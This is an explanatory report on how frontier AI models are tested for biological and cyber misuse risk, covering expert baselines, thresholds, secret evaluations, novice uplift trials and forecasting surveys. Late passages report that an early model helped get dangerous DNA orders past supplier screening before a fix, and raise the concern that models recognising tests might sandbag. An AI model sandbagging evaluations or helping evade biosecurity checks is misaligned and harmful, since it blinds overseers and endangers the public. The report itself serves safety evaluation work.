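That cooperation can depend on politics, so a British virologist with her government's highest clearance may still have no model to test. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A US official explained that US systems should be secure before partners receive the models, according to Mint's *White House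 wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of US organisations had access, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. *Great Britain*, in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, reprints the government's description of the lab as an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing, credits and access to models. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The description includes no rules for vetting experts or sharing test material. If the lab later tests its sponsors' models, it will have a conflict of interest that METR avoids by refusing payment.

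The European Union relies more on private evaluators. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI generally expects companies that sign it to bring in independent outside evaluators for models that may pose the most serious risks. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant field and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential commercial information they see.

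| Tester | Access to models | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|
| US centre and TRAINS agencies | Some unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | US government; the centre has stopped publishing its research |
| UK AISI | Some unreleased models, without details of their training | Developers and certain agencies; the public learns part |
| Expert under contract, such as Relman | One company's model before release | The company; others only as far as the agreement allows |

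### Secret tests and outside checking

Secrecy is most justified for the text of hazardous test items and their answers. Publication can't be undone, and one careless release could help attackers for years. Secrecy also keeps the test usable for the next model. But it also shields from scrutiny a tester who made a mistake or a company that would prefer a different result.

McCaslin and colleagues give reasons to take both dangers seriously. Developers often run these tests under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. Companies in other industries have deliberately misled the public about safety. Volkswagen, for example, manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith", but readers of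 a secret test's results have little else to rely on.

As a compromise, the STREAM standard allows an independent body to see the hazardous details and publish a statement about them. The statement's value depends on who signs it. The US centre would be a natural candidate, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring it more money and influence. The centre's budget of $10 million a year also limits its capacity to check other people's tests.

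An attesting body can check a large private test by reading a random sample of its items. If an auditor draws 30 items and finds no wrong answer keys, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of all the keys are wrong. If she draws 60 and finds none, the limit falls to about 5%. This works only if she selects the items herself and has the expertise to spot a wrong key.

A developer can also prove that it didn't change a secret test after seeing the results. Before testing, it puts the questions, answer keys and pass marks in one file and runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. It then publishes the fingerprint. If it later changes even one character, the fingerprint won't match, and an auditor with access to the file will notice. The file should include random text so that outsiders can't guess a question and check the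 guess against the fingerprint. A dishonest developer could still publish fingerprints for several tests and mention only the one with a reassuring result, so the auditor has to see all the tests.

Much of the information readers need isn't hazardous. A developer can report nearly all the details about its experts that STREAM calls for without publishing any test questions. Gupta and colleagues had good reason to withhold their participants' attack plans, but they could have reported a coefficient of agreement between their graders without revealing anything hazardous.

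## How expert scores are used to set thresholds

A developer that fixes its pass marks before a test, so that nobody can move them afterwards, needs a basis for choosing them. The obvious one is how well people did on the same questions. But ten experts produce ten scores, so the developer has to combine these into one number and then decide what to conclude when a model beats it.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

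In an invented example, ten virologists take a 100-point test and score 12, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34, 40, 46, 58 and 70. They then meet, discuss each question and submit joint answers, which score 62. The organisers also give the test to several hand-picked teams, the best of which scores 75. A new model scores 50.

| Comparator | Mark | Model with 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 32 | Passes |
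| Mean of the experts | 35.6 | Passes |
| 80th percentile | 46 | Passes |
| Joint answers of all ten | 62 | Fails |
| Best individual | 70 | Fails |
| Best team | 75 | Fails |

A model can outperform eight of ten experts and still score below the expert consensus, so a model report could truthfully state either result. A developer that chooses the comparison after seeing the score can pick whichever sounds better.

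High percentiles are also sensitive to individual scores in small samples. Here the 80th percentile is one virologist's score. If she had scored 56 instead of 46, the threshold would have been 56 and the model would have failed, but the median would still be 32.

Developers should choose which expert score to use as a threshold based on the threat they are worried about. A lone attacker has no specialist to ask, so a model that matches even an ordinary specialist would change what they can attempt, and the median expert score is a sensible threshold. A government weapons programme already employs specialists who can confer, so it gains little from advice below the level of its own teams. If a developer is worried about lone attackers but waits until its model beats a team of experts, it will act too late.

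GPT-5.3 Codex scored just above the median expert on OpenAI's ProtocolQA Open-Ended test, but well below the experts' consensus score. OpenAI made the test by rewriting 108 of FutureHouse's multiple-choice protocol questions so that test-takers answer in their own words. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience took it for comparison. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%, according to OpenAI's 2025 model cards. In 2026, OpenAI reported 43.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex.

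OpenAI uses a different kind of mark for TroubleshootingBench, which it built from scientists' own laboratory protocols. The mark is the 80th percentile score among 12 scientists with doctorates, which is 36.4%. With 12 people, that is close to the third-best score, so two or three individuals largely determine it. Readers told only that a model is "above the expert mark" on both tests would not know that the marks mean such different things.

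### What a pass rules in or out

Failing an expert-written test is stronger evidence than passing it. In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could really help someone make a weapon. Of models that could, 95% would pass the test, but so would 60% of those that couldn't, because answering questions is easier than guiding a person through the work. By Bayes' rule, failing the test lowers the chance from 20% to 3%, while passing raises it only to 28%.

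A 28% chance isn't enough to justify releasing the model without safeguards, but the developer can't honestly say the model is dangerous either. It has learned only that this test no longer provides reassurance. Under a cautious policy, the developer applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out the danger, while under a permissive one it waits for positive evidence of danger.

Anthropic has treated a model as lacking a capability if it scores below a "rule-out" mark, and as having it if it scores above a separate "rule-in" mark. The forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* applies these marks to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to the post, Opus 4 exceeded the rule-in mark for AI Safety Level 3, a tier of stricter safeguards, on only one test, which was part of a long virology task.

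Anthropic gave the model the stricter safeguards anyway. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was a trial in which novices using the model made notable gains in planning how to acquire a bioweapon. For the next tier, several Anthropic models had scored above the rule-out mark on some computational tasks, and the company found it hard to decide how much capability should trigger the tier. More models fall between a developer's two marks when they are set further apart, and the developer has to rely on judgement for those models.

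### Human marks in recent model reports

OpenAI still runs the biology tests for which it has human scores. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026), for a life-science model, covers both sets of protocol questions and a multi-select virology test, as well as tests of predictions about proteins and viruses.

In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol met its High threshold in biology and chemistry, and it applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, notes that results on the High-level biology tests were slightly lower than the previous model's. The drop didn't change the classification. Once a company has placed its models in a tier, small changes in the scores that put them there have little practical effect.

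OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, with no human score. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. A developer can check whether a model meets these thresholds without knowing how many professionals could do the same.

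People still take part as testers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* describes the evidence for the first Critical rating, which went to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for its predecessor. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, and in expert-led tests it broke into a hardened browser. OpenAI then restricted the public version, which refuses advanced requests such as writing a working exploit. A result like the browser attack is more convincing than a score above a median, because the exploit either runs or doesn't. But it depends on which systems the experts chose to test the model on, and a failure to find flaws would have been weaker evidence.

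Anthropic's thresholds refer to human expertise without setting a number. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) distinguishes CB-1, which concerns making known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having only CB-1 capabilities. The model differed modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged to fall short of CB-2, and it kept several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

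Anthropic reasoned the same way about the previous Opus model. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's card, reports that Anthropic treated a threshold as crossed if earlier models had crossed it. If Mythos had not crossed a threshold and Opus 5 was about as capable, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 hadn't crossed it either. The commentator finds this sensible but complains that the company relies on impressions because models have saturated the tests of autonomy.

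McCaslin and colleagues warned about this ratchet. If each of five successive models is 4% more capable than the last, each comparison shows only a small gain, but the fifth model is about 22% more capable than the one Anthropic originally judged. A human score would not drift this way, because the people who set it don't improve with each release.

In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. A comparison with experts cannot establish this on its own, because the harm depends on how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. In biology, Reed and colleagues found that the company's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models.

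### Novices with models

A threshold based on expert scores assumes that if a model knows as much as a specialist, someone without training could use it to do a specialist's work. Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption with novices, and their results seem to conflict.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some novices had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while the experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while the experts scored 31.0%. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, on which the experts scored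 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

The study's main figure, that access to models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. This is still a large effect. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above one, the value that would indicate no effect.

The novices' lead over the experts is harder to interpret, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, whereas the novices had models and ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Nobody tested experts who had both the models and the time, so the result doesn't show that training has stopped mattering.

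Novices also got less out of the models than they could have. OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% on the virology test by itself, while novices without AI scored 5.1%. Using models closed a little under 60% of that gap, though this share is approximate because the two scores come from different runs. Even when they were completely certain of an answer, novices with models were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste weeks.

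One task set, a long virology design problem, showed no benefit from the models. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding it was the part of the task where models would have helped most.

#### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the other study, which the non-profit Active Site ran in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience and spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. A random half could use the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

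The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble two pieces of circular DNA and produce a type of virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They handed in their samples under coded names, so the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

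Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Other measures favoured the group with models. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, they found that 21 of the steps were reached by more people with models than without. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis, which gave an estimated success rate on a typical task 1.4 times as high with models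 as without (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The trial was too small given how few participants finished. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the lower actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

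#### How both results can be true

Low statistical power can't fully explain why the laboratory result differed from the result on the computer tasks. The computer tasks showed a 3.5-fold improvement, which lies outside the trial's interval for the core sequence. The effect in the laboratory was probably smaller, as there are good reasons to expect.

At the bench, a novice has to recognise that cells look unhealthy before she can ask why, whereas a written question already describes the problem. Forty per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although troubleshooting often depends on what an experiment looks like. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette.

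The models were also wrong about things that written tests may not cover. In the DNA assembly task, they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Small gains at individual stages are also hard to detect from the completion rate of a long project. If a project has ten stages and a novice has a 75% chance of getting through each, she completes it 5.6% of the time. If a model raises her chance to 80% at the five stages where advice helps, she completes it 7.8% of the time, a 1.4-fold improvement that matches the pooled estimate. In two groups of 77 people, that would mean about six completions instead of four. The group with models would still, by chance, have fewer completions than the other group about one time in four.

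The two studies therefore measured different steps in turning knowledge into a result. A model can supply most of a text product, such as a DNA design or a diagnosis, but when the product is a living culture, the novice has to do the work the model can't. An expert-level score on written questions is good evidence about a model's help with text products but poor evidence about its help with growing a culture.

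The trial had no group of trained biologists, so nobody knows how many of them would have finished in the same time with the same bare instructions. If only 30% of specialists could do it, a 5% success rate among the trial's participants would look less reassuring than if 95% could.

Both studies also used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because later models and tools may make fewer errors and people may learn to use them better.

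### Converting scores into risk

Policymakers ultimately want to know how likely a catastrophe is. No test measures that, so researchers ask experts to estimate it from test results.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the institute asked how the answer would change if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

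Most participants thought AI would not reach that mark until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The first model to beat the median virologist had come out only 14 months earlier, so AI reached the most demanding human baseline soon after one of the least demanding.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5%. The experts were imagining a world they considered unlikely, and they may have assumed that AI which could match a top team so soon would be good at everything else too. A later survey by the same institute, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, allows a rough check. The institute questioned 77 people after August 2025, when models had already passed the team mark. Their median estimate for a similar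 event in 2028 was again 0.3%. It should have been much higher if passing the mark had made experts five times as worried. However, these were different people, and some may not have known about the virology result.

In the later survey, Parry and colleagues also tested experts' judgement by asking everyone to predict the results of the laboratory trial before they came out.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, with models |
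|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate group. With only 17 of them, the differences between the groups are not statistically significant, although the ranking held up in most of Parry and colleagues' checks. Specialists who have done a procedure hundreds of times may have forgotten how many ways a beginner can fail. This matters for thresholds because developers ask the same kinds of people which test scores should worry them.

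After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk modestly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their estimates also moved closer together, but it is unclear whether this was because of the trial's results or because they had seen each other's forecasts. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, they put the risk at 0.7%. They evidently regard a laboratory trial as relevant evidence, though a fivefold effect in the laboratory would only about double their estimate of the risk.

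Safeguards changed the experts' risk estimates as much as AI capabilities did. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the exact threshold a developer sets matters less than whether effective safeguards follow when a model crosses it.

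#### The Delphi study of cyber risk

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to trace every step from a model's test score to the damage from cyberattacks. For each of nine kinds of attack, they estimated yearly harm by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts first reviewed the values for a world without AI. Then the team asked how each factor would change if a model could solve tasks of a given difficulty in Cybench and in BountyBench, another set of security tasks.

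In a Delphi study, nine security experts separately estimated figures for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They disagreed most about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, none of which has an upper limit. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

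Multiplying the estimates makes such disagreements larger. If the experts' estimates of three of the factors each typically vary threefold, and the errors are independent, the product typically varies nearly sevenfold. A threshold in dollars would be just as uncertain.

For the other attacks, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts' probabilities were similar to those of the human experts, but they usually predicted a smaller increase in the other factors and expressed more certainty. In seven of the nine cases, the AI models available at the time raised the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They published the figures so that critics can identify the particular number they dispute, which is harder when a panel says only that the risk is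 "high".

#### A common threshold

Developers' thresholds differ so much that the same model could trigger safeguards at one company and not at another. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed in July 2026 that companies share a minimum threshold and a way to measure it, while remaining free to set stricter ones. For cyber and biological misuse, the common unit would be expected harm:

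*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that one succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. The proposal then multiplies the result by a number for how widely the developer releases the model, with access through a public interface counting as one.

In a hypothetical example, criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain attack, 2% succeed and each success causes $5 million in harm, for a total of $100 million. With AI, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the total to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. If the developer restricts the model to vetted customers and exposure falls to a fifth, the added harm falls to $25 million. The same model could therefore exceed the threshold under one form of release but not another,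 and a rule based only on a test score can't account for that.

This formula has no separate term for expert scores, so whether a model beats a professional matters only if it changes the number of attempts, how often they succeed or the damage they do. Anterola and colleagues estimate those changes using results from a test in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and their own assumptions, which they offer as illustrations.

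They found the cyber policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic only partly compatible. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a shared minimum at that level looks achievable. The other two companies have no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic postponed defining a cyber threshold, then dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, although it still tests for cyber skills and applies cyber safeguards.

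They concluded that the evidence on biology is too thin to support any number. Cybercrime is common enough to count, so they start from an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, though that figure is uncertain by a factor of two to five. Large biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often attempts succeed. As a result, developers have no way to turn their expert baselines in biology, which are the most detailed they have, into expected harm.

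### When every model passes

The main reasons to use an expert score as an early warning are practical. Testers can compare every new model with it in days, before release and before anyone is harmed. If a model falls short of the score despite good elicitation, testers also get real reassurance with little effort.

But a baseline can give early warning only if it exists before models reach it. SecureBio published its virology baseline more than a year after the first model had passed the median, so the warning was already out of date.

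Leading models now score far above the expert baseline. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on the virology test, three points above its predecessor. SecureBio now puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. The model scored about the same on a new version of the test that makes shortcuts harder, and worse than earlier models on two of SecureBio's other question sets. None of these differences could change a verdict that depends on whether a model beats the median expert.

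SecureBio's test of the model's safeguards did lead to a change. SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. When everyone accepts that a model has a dangerous skill, specialists' time is better spent testing whether the public can get at it than measuring the skill again.

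A low score can also lose its value. According to the commentary on GPT-6.2, Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. The commentary's author worries that a model might deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging). There is no proof that this explains the small drop in the biology results. But expert marks are most useful for ruling dangers out, and a low score could no longer do that if models could sandbag undetected.

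Developers are replacing expert scores with other kinds of evidence. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several tests that OpenAI uses. In Bio-Probe, a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. The answers come from the experiments, so the score is not limited by what experts know. In another test, by Sequitur Research, the model runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. The drawback of dropping the human comparison is that developers have no baseline for judging whether a score is high. OpenAI, for example, has not yet set a threshold for the Sequitur test.

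OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of Astra without safeguards in a secure setting. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without special knowledge might, to see whether the model would suggest new biological threats. They concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Turner quotes their reason, that the model struggles to combine known concepts in creative ways. Two experts can notice things that aren't in any answer key, but nobody has measured their error rate, and two others might have reached a different verdict.

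Evaluators can still use the old thresholds to tell when a small company's model, or one that anyone can download, reaches the level that leading models reached in 2024 and 2025. They can also use them to test whether a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a model, since its score should then fall back below the experts'.

Repeating the laboratory trial on each new generation of models would answer the question about novices more directly, but it would be very expensive. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the success rate with models to reach 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% by 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, detecting a rise to 11% with 80% power would take about 650 people in each group, more than eight times as many in total as Active Site recruited, and about 200,000 hours in the laboratory at 156 hours each. Counting how many steps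 each person completes would require fewer people, because even those who never finish provide data. A developer could then set its threshold at a stated increase in novices' progress, though someone would still have to decide which steps matter most.
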